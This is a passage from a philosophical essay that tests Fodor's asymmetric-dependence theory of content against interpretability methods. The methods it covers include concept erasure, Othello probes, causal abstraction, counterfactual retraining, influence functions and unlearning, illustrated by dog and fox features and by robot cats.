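*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) tested five image networks against criteria from Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts*, but did not test asymmetric dependence. Fodor required, among other things, that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as mental causes and effects. Lovering and Pavlick turned some of these requirements into four tests.

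Their pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick", with 1,000 training examples of each. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the networks' activations to predict the class and, separately, to detect each component concept. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove a concept.

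The networks passed the first three tests, with some variation:

- A picture's class label should depend on the features that define the class. Accuracy was about 98%. When 99% of each class had its own colour in training, the pretrained networks still scored about 75% on pictures without that pattern, where chance was 5.6%.
- A concept should have the same representation in different combinations. Classifiers trained on some combinations recognised the concept in new ones, with an accuracy of around 75% in the harder version and more in the easier one.
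- Removing one concept should leave the others in place. The classifiers mostly lost the removed concept and kept the rest, though less reliably in the harder version.

In the fourth test, removing a concept was supposed to damage the network's ability to use it. Without layout information, the classifier that named the class should have had to guess the layout and been right one time in three, but its accuracy stayed far above that in all five networks. Further rounds of removal also failed, because they damaged all the concepts together.

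The third and fourth results together show a risk in testing Fodor's dependence clause. One classifier could no longer detect the layout, but another still used it. An experimenter who relies on a separate classifier to confirm that the dog link is broken may leave a route from dogs to F intact, so she has to check F's own response to dogs after the change.

Lovering and Pavlick allow that the representations may not be at fault. Their erasure method removes only linear information, and they reported results after its first round, which removes the most prominent direction. They also suggest that a network may represent "oval" and "horizontal" separately but have a further symbol for the combination, on which the class label depends directly. If so, Fodor's clauses might apply to that symbol, because it could be simple even though "dax" has a definition.

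Lovering and Pavlick looked for signs that the components combine across layers. Networks generally recognised the components in earlier layers than the combinations, and overall error rates were close to what one would expect if the combinations were built from the components. On individual pictures, however, the errors for components and combinations mostly didn't match until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, since two classifiers that are both guessing can disagree even if they depend on the same representation.

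Like the dependence test, the third test removes one thing and measures another, then does the reverse. But it measures dependence between two concepts, whereas Fodor's clause concerns two causes of one symbol. To adapt the test, a researcher could take the output for "dax" as F and compare true daxes with the blicks that also activate it. She would then break the link between daxes and F and measure the link between blicks and F, then do the reverse.

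### Use and error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. In one of Harding's examples, BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation, that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb, requires a state that represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

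Harding counts an activation as an error if it leads later processing to treat an input as having a property it lacks. Fodor instead identifies an error by how one cause of the activation depends on another. In networks A and B, later layers might treat every activation of F as a sign of a dog. Harding's approach could then count activations caused by foxes as errors in both networks, while under Fodor's clauses F does not have the content dog in network B.

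Using later effects has the advantage that researchers can alter F directly and observe the result. But the disjunction problem returns, because the same response to a fox is an error if the property is dog and correct if it is dog-or-fox. Harding can reply that an activation that makes the system treat foxes as dogs may lower the system's score on the task. That reply brings the account close to a function-based theory, and in a labelled task the score depends on how people used the labels.

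*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to both the task criterion and the error criterion. It argues that tying representation to one task makes claims about representation less general, so they explain less. It also argues that the possibility of misrepresentation needn't be a criterion for diagnosing representation, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. This may be right if the only question is whether a state represents something, but it doesn't help decide whether the state represents dog or dog-or-fox, because those contents differ in which responses count as errors.

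### Board positions and cities

In the board game Othello, a player who traps the opponent's discs between two of his own flips them to his colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% for a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so memorising whole games can't explain the result.

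They then trained probes to read the colour of each tile from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but more complex probes got the error down to 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this isn't enough to show that the model uses the board state, since a complex probe might recover the moves from the activations and compute the board from them. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one tile, and checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board.

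They did this for 1,000 positions that could arise in a legal game and 1,000 that couldn't. They counted as errors both the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal ones it missed. Relative to the altered boards, the predictions had an average of 2.68 and 2.59 errors without the intervention, and 0.12 and 0.06 with it. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that the representations meet an early requirement of Fodor's, that a representation have causal powers. They also mention later evidence that a patchwork of simpler rules contributes to the model's legal moves.

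These interventions set the state of a tile directly, so they provide evidence about its effects but not about which moves cause it. In an example Li and colleagues describe, changing one layer wasn't enough because the next layer changed the tile back, so they had to repeat the change in later layers. An experimenter who breaks the dog link at one layer could likewise find that information arriving by another route restores it at the next.

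The choice of label mattered too. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes do work if their labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty", because the model encodes a disc's colour relative to the player whose turn it is. Simple vector arithmetic on the directions the probes found was enough to control the model's predictions. An attempt to break the link from black discs would have mixed two opposite states, "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's.

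Othello would be a good setting for a first test of asymmetric dependence, because a computer can generate as many games as a researcher needs and determine the correct state of every tile. The researcher could look for games in which the direction for "mine" is active on a tile that holds the opponent's disc. She could then break the route by which correct cases activate the direction and check whether mistaken cases still activate it. The direction's content would have to be a position in the abstract game, because the randomly generated games involved no physical discs.

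*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can separate several facts about the same thing. Its dataset covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. In one example, the language model processes "Paris is in the continent of" while the researchers replace a candidate feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the model's answer should change from Europe to Asia, but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same replacement.

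Their Cause score is the proportion of cases in which the intended fact changes, and their Iso score is the proportion in which the other facts stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two. The most effective method they tested on the language model Llama2-7B was one they trained to meet both requirements at once, using directions spread over many neurons.

Separate scores for each pair of facts could reveal an asymmetry that is lost in the average. Huang and colleagues note that a city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. If a model worked out continents from countries, changing the country from France to Japan would also change the continent, whereas changing the continent might not change the country. Their Iso score would penalise the first effect as a failure to separate the facts, though they accept that some facts may be inseparable and that this would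 be informative. Such a pattern would be asymmetric dependence inside a real model, but between two facts about one city rather than two causes of one feature.

### Choosing breaks from the computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect a state's content to the computation in which it plays a part. They say that a network implements an algorithm when groups of its units correspond to the algorithm's variables and interventions have matching effects in both. In symbols, if L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, then

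τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

In one example, an algorithm receives four binary digits. One variable records whether the first two match, another records whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if those variables agree and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. A network of thirteen units implements this algorithm, with a pair of hidden units for each variable. If the network's final number is zero, it translates to an output of 1, and if the number is positive, it translates to 0. For the same input, if an experimenter gives the second pair of hidden units the values they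 have when the last two digits match, the final number falls from 1.99 to zero. The translated output therefore changes from 0 to 1, just as the algorithm's output does when its second variable changes.

This suggests a less arbitrary way to choose breaks in network A. The network's simplest algorithm has one variable, "dog-shaped", between the photograph and F. A hard intervention, as Geiger and colleagues use the term, fixes a variable at some value regardless of its usual causes. Fixing "dog-shaped" at "no" stops both dogs and foxes from activating F. Adding a suppressor is different because it gives F a new cause. If the experimenter may use only hard interventions on this variable, the dog and fox links to F depend on each other, so F means neither dog nor fox. The best remaining candidate for F's meaning is the dog-like shape, which brings back the distality problem.

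Fodor might welcome the exclusion of suppressors, because he required all else to stay equal when a link breaks. But he can't exclude them in general and keep the first row of results for network A, which gives F the content dog, because that result depends on a suppressor for foxes.

Researchers can also disagree about which variables to use. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four digits and has no variable for whether the last two match. Relabelling combinations of its variables translates it exactly into the first circuit, provided that one also translates the permitted interventions. What counts as fixing a single variable therefore depends on how one divides the system. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose standards for these translations may allow too many claims about representation. Researchers who apply Fodor's test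 to the same network but divide it differently may get different results about which links break.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state which interventions a claim covers and which explanations they can't distinguish with their results. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. The lowest rung is for associations, such as a label that predicts when a feature is active. The next is for interventions, which support claims about what a certain change does on average. The top rung is for claims about what would have happened in a particular case, which Joshi and colleagues consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

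For a fully specified edit to a network with fixed weights, the top rung is less of an obstacle. A researcher can show network A a particular fox, cut the connection, and show it the same fox again to learn what that edit would have done in that case. Repeating the experiment won't settle whether the edit is the right way for dogs to stop activating F. Following the advice of Joshi and colleagues, she could report that the links in network A depend on each other if she may only cut connections, but are independent if she may only add suppressors. The links in network B are independent either way.

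## Removing or changing the training data

A researcher can remove all the photographs of dogs from a network's training data and train a second network on the rest, instead of cutting connections in the finished network. If foxes activate feature F only because dogs do, we might expect foxes not to activate the matching feature in the second network. This method, counterfactual training, uses a second model to find out what the first would have been like without certain examples.

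A full version of the test needs at least four networks. One trains on all the photographs, one on everything except dogs, and one on everything except foxes. The fourth trains with a random selection of photographs removed, because a network with less data may get worse at everything. The researcher finds the feature in each network that best matches F, shows it both animals, and measures how much weaker each link is than in the fourth network. The results would favour dog as F's content if foxes no longer activated the feature in the network trained without dogs, but dogs still activated it in the network trained without foxes.

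Researchers studying how language models learn grammar have run experiments much like this, but they measured which sentences a model assigns higher probability rather than which features are active.

### A phrase the model never saw

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a language model could learn this construction without seeing it. Their corpus, BabyLM, has 100 million tokens, which is closer than most models' training data to the amount of language a person encounters. They found the construction 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of the utterances, and removed all of these. They then trained 12-layer models from scratch, with three random starts for each version of the corpus.

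The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated clearly acceptable. A model got a phrase right only if it ranked the phrase above all four corrupted versions, such as one with the adjective and the number swapped, so guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%. Models trained without the construction scored 47%, so their advantage over guessing was about 64% as large.

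The search may have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald also replaced 300 of the phrases with scrambled versions to test whether a few hundred stray examples could teach a model a word order. The scrambled phrases made almost no difference.

Next, Misra and Mahowald removed more common constructions that might have taught the model the rare one. "A few days" puts "a" before a plural noun, and "six months is a long time" treats a plural measure as one thing. Models that had never seen the rare construction gave it a probability 36.5% lower on average when such sentences were also removed. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more similar to the rare construction, had almost no effect. Misra and Mahowald repeated other utterances to keep the amount of text the same. Removing a much larger random part of the corpus did less harm than removing the measure phrases.

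This case suits Fodor's theory better than dogs do, because the things represented are themselves text. Suppose a feature is active on plural phrases that count as one unit, and both "a few days" and "a beautiful five days" activate it. The results suggest that the rarer phrase, "a beautiful five days", came to activate the feature partly because "a few days" did. But Misra and Mahowald did not test the reverse by removing the rare phrase and measuring the effect on "a few days". Removing its 2,448 examples would probably have made little difference, because "a few days" is more than twenty times as common.

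Removing the common constructions had a much smaller effect when the rare phrase was in the training data. A model can evidently learn the phrase from examples of it or from related constructions, and either source can partly make up for the loss of the other.

### Fifteen phenomena and both directions

Patil and colleagues (2024) did the same for 15 grammatical phenomena and called the method filtered corpus training. A chapter on the method in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a corpus without sentences whose subject is modified by a prepositional phrase, such as "the dog in the garden barks". If a model trained on this corpus still prefers the grammatical sentences of this type, it must have learned from indirect evidence, which is sentences that bear on a construction without containing it. Filtering had little effect on either of the two kinds of model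 that Patil and colleagues tested.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found only weak generalisation, according to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Dai, Zhou and colleagues tried to identify which sentences models learn from. They used the same 15 phenomena as Patil and colleagues, with models of 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they estimated which sentences most supported the model's grammatical preferences and discarded any that contained the phenomenon. They then retrained without the top 60,000 of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

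The tests were pairs of sentences like "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". For every phenomenon and all five random starts, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the tests lowered accuracy less.

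For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of them also did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. This comparison favours the indirect evidence, because Dai and colleagues chose it for its estimated effect, whereas they chose the direct examples at random and left the rest in the corpus. Some of the indirect evidence was also very close to direct. For example, the preference for "this sketch" was supported by the sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products", which follows the same rule but contains a noun that was not on the filter's list. Even so, the results suggest that the ability to handle Xs can depend a good deal on examples that are not Xs.

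Dai and colleagues tested both directions by measuring accuracy on all 15 phenomena after each removal. For any two phenomena, their results show how removing the evidence for each affected accuracy on the other. Removing a phenomenon's own evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's evidence. Removing another's evidence lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points when the two phenomena belonged to the same grammatical category and 0.4 when they didn't.

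They compare these averages and don't look for pairs in which removing the evidence for one phenomenon harms the other but not the reverse. Such pairs might be hard to find. Related phenomena shared 11.7% of their indirect evidence on average, and removing the evidence for either one removes the shared sentences, which would tend to harm both. The phenomena are also separate abilities, whereas Fodor's clause is about different causes of a single symbol. Someone could come closer to testing that clause by recording a feature in the retrained models and seeing which constructions still activate it.

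### Estimating the effect without retraining

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their method, using about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics processors. The same procedure would take far too much computing for a large commercial model, so researchers also use substitutes that need less.

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if it lost one training example. Let θ̂ be the trained weights, N the number of examples, and f any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. The gradient g_i records how the loss on example *i* changes as each weight changes, and q does the same for f. The matrix H measures how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂. Then

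f(θ̂ without *i*) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and the loss on an example z is (θ − z)²/2. Training on 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives a weight of 5, the average. If f is the weight itself, q and H are both 1, and the gradient for the example 8 is 5 − 8 = −3. The formula gives an estimated change in the weight of −3/4 if this example is removed. Retraining on 2, 4 and 6 gives a weight of 4, so the actual change is −1. With thousands of examples, the estimate would be almost exact.

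In a real network the estimate is much rougher. H is too large to invert, so researchers approximate it, and the loss doesn't have the simple bowl shape the formula assumes. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret the score as how strongly the finished model would respond to a small change in an example's weight, not as a prediction of what retraining would do. They used the score to select sentences, then retrained the model to show that those sentences mattered.

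A researcher could set f to F's average activation on foxes and calculate the influence of each training photograph of a dog on it. The average is a better choice than the rate at which foxes push F above the threshold, because the formula requires a smooth quantity and that rate changes in jumps. Dai and colleagues had the same problem with accuracy, so they replaced it with a smooth function of the difference between two sentences' log-probabilities.

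An advantage of this method is that F remains the same feature in the same network. But the change it estimates is tiny, and a tiny change can weaken a link without breaking it. Dai and colleagues warn that influence functions may also miss redundancy, where the network changes only when a whole group of examples is removed. If a network was trained on ten thousand examples of dogs, removing any one of them would hardly affect it, but removing them all might leave it with no dog feature.

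Fine-tuning makes a larger change by continuing to train the finished network on altered data. For example, the researcher could show the network more dogs and penalise it whenever a dog activates F. The fine-tuned network is a poor substitute for one that never saw dogs, because it keeps most of what it learned from them. But it is arguably a better test of Fodor's clause, because fine-tuning breaks the link between dogs and F in a network that already has it.

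As with concept erasure, the choice of data determines how the link breaks. In network A, fine-tuning on dogs and empty fields may weaken the shared detector's connection to F, which would also stop foxes from activating F. If the data also include foxes that must still activate F, fine-tuning will produce something like the suppressor for dogs.

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on certain material. A typical method raises the model's loss on that material and keeps it low on everything else. The usual standard of success is a model retrained without the material, so even a perfect method would only reproduce the retraining experiment with less compute. An imperfect method may stop a model from producing text about dogs by changing its last layers, while an earlier feature still responds to dogs as before. A test of F that used unlearning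 would therefore have to check F itself rather than the model's answers.

Researchers can also estimate the effect of changing the training data without changing it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, using a causal framework and observational data. They found that simple statistics, such as how often words occur together, influence the facts a model predicts. Any such estimate is difficult because the statistics have causes of their own. "Paris" and "France" often appear together because Paris is in France and many sentences say so. To isolate the effect of how often two words occur together, a researcher has to identify and adjust for whatever else affects both that frequency and the prediction. Removing sentences at random avoids much of this problem, but removing every sentence of one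 kind doesn't, because those sentences also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Finding the same feature again

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts will differ, so retraining a single network without certain examples can't show that their removal caused a change. In Dai and colleagues' models, the standard deviation of accuracy between starts was 0.5 points for agreement between a determiner and its noun, but 2.5 points for agreement across a relative clause. A two-point loss would be some evidence of an effect on determiner-noun agreement, but very little evidence of one on agreement across a relative clause.

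To deal with this, they gave each retrained model the same starting weights as the model they compared it with, and the same data order apart from the missing sentences. In all five pairs, removing the indirect evidence was worse than removing random sentences. If the choice of sentences made no difference, the probability of all five results being in that direction would be 1/32, or about 3%.

Averaging over several starts suits claims about how models learn, but Fodor's theory assigns content to one symbol in one thinker, so an average is harder to interpret. If the fox link disappears in three of five networks retrained without dogs, we have learned something about networks of this type, but it isn't clear whether F in the original network resembles F in those three or in the other two.

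A researcher studying features has to find F again in each retrained network, whereas accuracy can be compared by giving every network the same test. Matching neurons by position may work if two networks started with the same weights and were trained on nearly the same data. Otherwise, the researcher can compare how units respond to the same inputs, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic-script units.

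Matching features between networks by their activity is risky, because the researcher may use the responses she wants to explain. Suppose F is active on 90 of 100 dogs and 30 of 100 foxes. In a network trained without dogs, one feature is active on 28 of the same foxes and 10 of the dogs, and another is active on 60 of the dogs and no foxes. She will choose the first feature and report that the fox link survived if she matches by response to foxes, but choose the second and report that the link disappeared if she matches by response to dogs.

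She could match features by their responses to other inputs, such as wolves and stuffed toys, or by their effects on later layers. Neither method is neutral, since the links from wolves and toys may themselves have formed because of dogs, and matching by effects makes a test of a feature's causes also depend on how the feature is used. She could at least choose the matching rule before looking at the results for foxes, and report what the other rules would have given.

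The second network may also have no feature that counts as F, because training without dogs in the data may not have produced one. In that case foxes wouldn't activate F, but that would be no better evidence of dependence than getting the same result by setting F to zero.

### How a link formed and what it needs now

Even if features could be matched perfectly between the original and retrained networks, retraining would show only what a link needed in order to form. Fodor required the dependence to hold between links at one time, which is how he dealt with Pavlov's bell. Either kind of dependence can exist without the other.

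Suppose foxes and wolves alone are enough to teach network A its dog-shape detector. In a version of A trained without dogs, foxes will then activate the feature that matches F. In A itself, cutting the detector's connection to F still stops both dogs and foxes from activating F. Network B has separate detectors for dogs and foxes. Suppose the fox detector became connected to F only because training on dogs had already made F useful for recognising animals. In a version of B trained without dogs, foxes would have no route to the matching feature, but in B itself, foxes activate F whatever happens to the dogs' route.

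| Network | After training without dogs, do foxes activate the matching feature? | After a cut to the dogs' route in the finished network, do foxes activate F? |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a shared detector | Yes | No |
| B, with separate detectors | No | Yes |

The fox link depends on the dog link in B but not in A according to the retraining test, and in A but not in B according to the cutting test. Fodor's clause requires the cutting test.

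Removing a kind of example also doesn't necessarily break its link. A fox at dusk may well activate the dog feature in a network trained without foxes, and such a network is probably more likely than most to confuse the two. Misra and Mahowald's models likewise did well on a phrase that was missing from their training data. If the fox link remains after the foxes are left out, we can't use the fact that dogs still activate F to judge whether the dog link depends on the fox link. To break the fox link through training, a researcher would usually have to add foxes, labelled as foxes, so that the network learns the difference.

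A defender of retraining could answer that Fodor's clause is about nearby possible worlds and that a retrained network shows what happens in one of them. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, interprets the theory in roughly this way, though he acknowledges that Fodor disliked putting it in terms of possible worlds. He argues that a symbol with a single content must mean whatever causes it in the nearest world where only one kind of thing does. The world in which the network learned to tell dogs from foxes, so that only dogs activate the feature, looks like a candidate.

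Dai and colleagues' results give this answer some support. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon usually had little effect on the others, so a retrained model can behave much like the original in most respects. But A and B activate F for the same photographs and still differ in what depends on what. A retrained network might therefore behave almost identically to the original but have its connections arranged like B's when the original's were arranged like A's. Starting both networks from the same weights reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a different example early in training can affect every later adjustment.

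The defender could measure how near a possible world is by the number of training examples that would have to change. If the original data had 10,000 dogs and 500 foxes, teaching the network to exclude foxes might require changing only a few hundred labels, while teaching it to exclude dogs might require changing thousands. This measure doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, and here it favours dog. However, it favours whichever cause was more common in training. A child may see hundreds of pictures of elephants before she sees a real one, if she ever does, and that shouldn't make her symbol mean elephant picture.

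A further problem is that Boghossian quotes Fodor as saying that the worlds he had in mind are all impossible under the actual laws of nature, because each one breaks a lawful link. A retrained network is possible under those laws, since someone has trained it. If the law is that networks trained on these photographs come to respond to dogs, a network trained on other photographs doesn't break it. If the law concerns only systems with these particular weights, the retrained network isn't such a system, so its behaviour doesn't show what would happen if the law failed. This second reading also causes trouble for experiments that cut connections, but a network with one cut connection is at least recognisably the same network, with the rest of its weights unchanged.

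Retraining can still help explain a dependence found in another way, and do so without mentioning meaning. If cutting the route from "a few days" to a feature also stopped "a beautiful five days" from activating it, that would be evidence of a present dependence. Misra and Mahowald's results would then suggest how the dependence arose, which is that the model learned the rare phrase by extending what it had learned from the common one. Retraining could also suggest where to cut, by showing which examples are worth tracing through the finished network.

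### Robot cats and synthetic data

The difference between a symbol's history and its present links matters most when the training contained none of the things the symbol is supposed to mean. *On a causal theory of content* (Baker, 1989) describes someone who learns a symbol entirely from robot cats and then sees a real cat, which causes the same symbol. If the symbol means cat, everything she thought about the robots was mistaken. If it means robot cat, she is mistaken now about the real cat. If it means cat-or-robot-cat, she has made no mistake, and the disjunction problem seems to have returned.

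Fodor can reply that her lessons don't settle what the symbol means, for the reason he gave about Pavlov's dogs. We have to ask which link would survive if the other broke now. If she can't tell the robots from the cats, neither link can break without the other, so the symbol means neither cat alone nor robot cat alone. Fodor can accept that its content is disjunctive, since it is no objection to his theory that an unusual education can have this result. She can still make mistakes, such as applying the symbol to a ferret in the dark. The reply is reasonable, but it requires the disjunctive link to be more basic than each of its parts, and that didn't follow from the clauses in the case of jadeite and nephrite.

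The requirement of an actual cause adds the same complication as it did for jadeite, because her symbol can mean robot cat until she first sees a real cat, which changes its meaning. Boghossian objects to this kind of result with an imaginary substance, ABC, which people could distinguish from water only in gravity too strong for them to survive. If traces of ABC were in lakes and sometimes caused the symbol for water, Fodor's theory would have to include ABC in the symbol's content. Boghossian thinks ABC would be an impurity, as iron pyrites is among samples of gold, because a term for a natural kind names the kind that most of the local samples belong to.

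A network can easily be trained the way Baker's learner was. Suppose an engineer trains it only on computer-generated pictures of cats and then shows it photographs of real cats, which activate its cat feature. The pictures look as they do because artists copied real cats, or because a generator learned from photographs of them, so real cats are part of the feature's history. On Fodor's theory, that history doesn't make the feature mean cat, just as learning from robot cats doesn't make the learner's symbol mean robot cat.

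The test's result depends on how the photographs now reach the feature. If they use the same connections as the generated pictures, cutting connections cannot separate the two, and the feature is in much the same position as the learner's symbol. If the generated pictures also activate the feature more strongly, because they are cleaner or more typical, weakening the shared connections will make it appear to mean generated cats. The cartoon dog raised the same problem, but here the training data really did consist of the artificial examples.

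Boghossian's account of natural-kind terms gives a different answer, because it takes content to be fixed by the kind that most of the samples belong to. A network trained entirely on generated pictures has no samples of cats, so its feature would name whatever natural kind the pictures belong to, if they belong to one. If the training set also included a few photographs, they would count as impurities. A function-based theory could give either answer. Training selected the feature for its response to generated pictures, but an engineer who tests versions of the network on photographs and keeps only those that do well has also selected the feature for its response to photographed cats.

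Fiction differs from both cases, because fictional animals don't cause anything. Baker's robots are physical objects, so "robot cat" is a serious rival to "cat" as the content. For a model trained only on novels, which describe many dogs that never existed, the rival to "dog" would be "text about dogs". The model's dog feature could still respond if a user typed a true report of a real dog, and might well do so through connections formed in training on the novels. A real dog would then be an actual cause of the response, as the theory requires, but the link from dogs to the feature wouldn't be more basic than the link from text.

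A dragon can never meet that requirement, so Fodor would have to treat the symbol for it as a compound. A researcher could check whether a model's dragon feature is a compound by training other models on stories that mention wings, scales and fire but never dragons. If a matching feature appeared in those models and responded to the first story about a dragon, that would be some evidence that the original model builds its dragon feature from parts. The researcher would then need to cut the connections from the features for those parts in the original model to test whether its dragon feature still depends on them.
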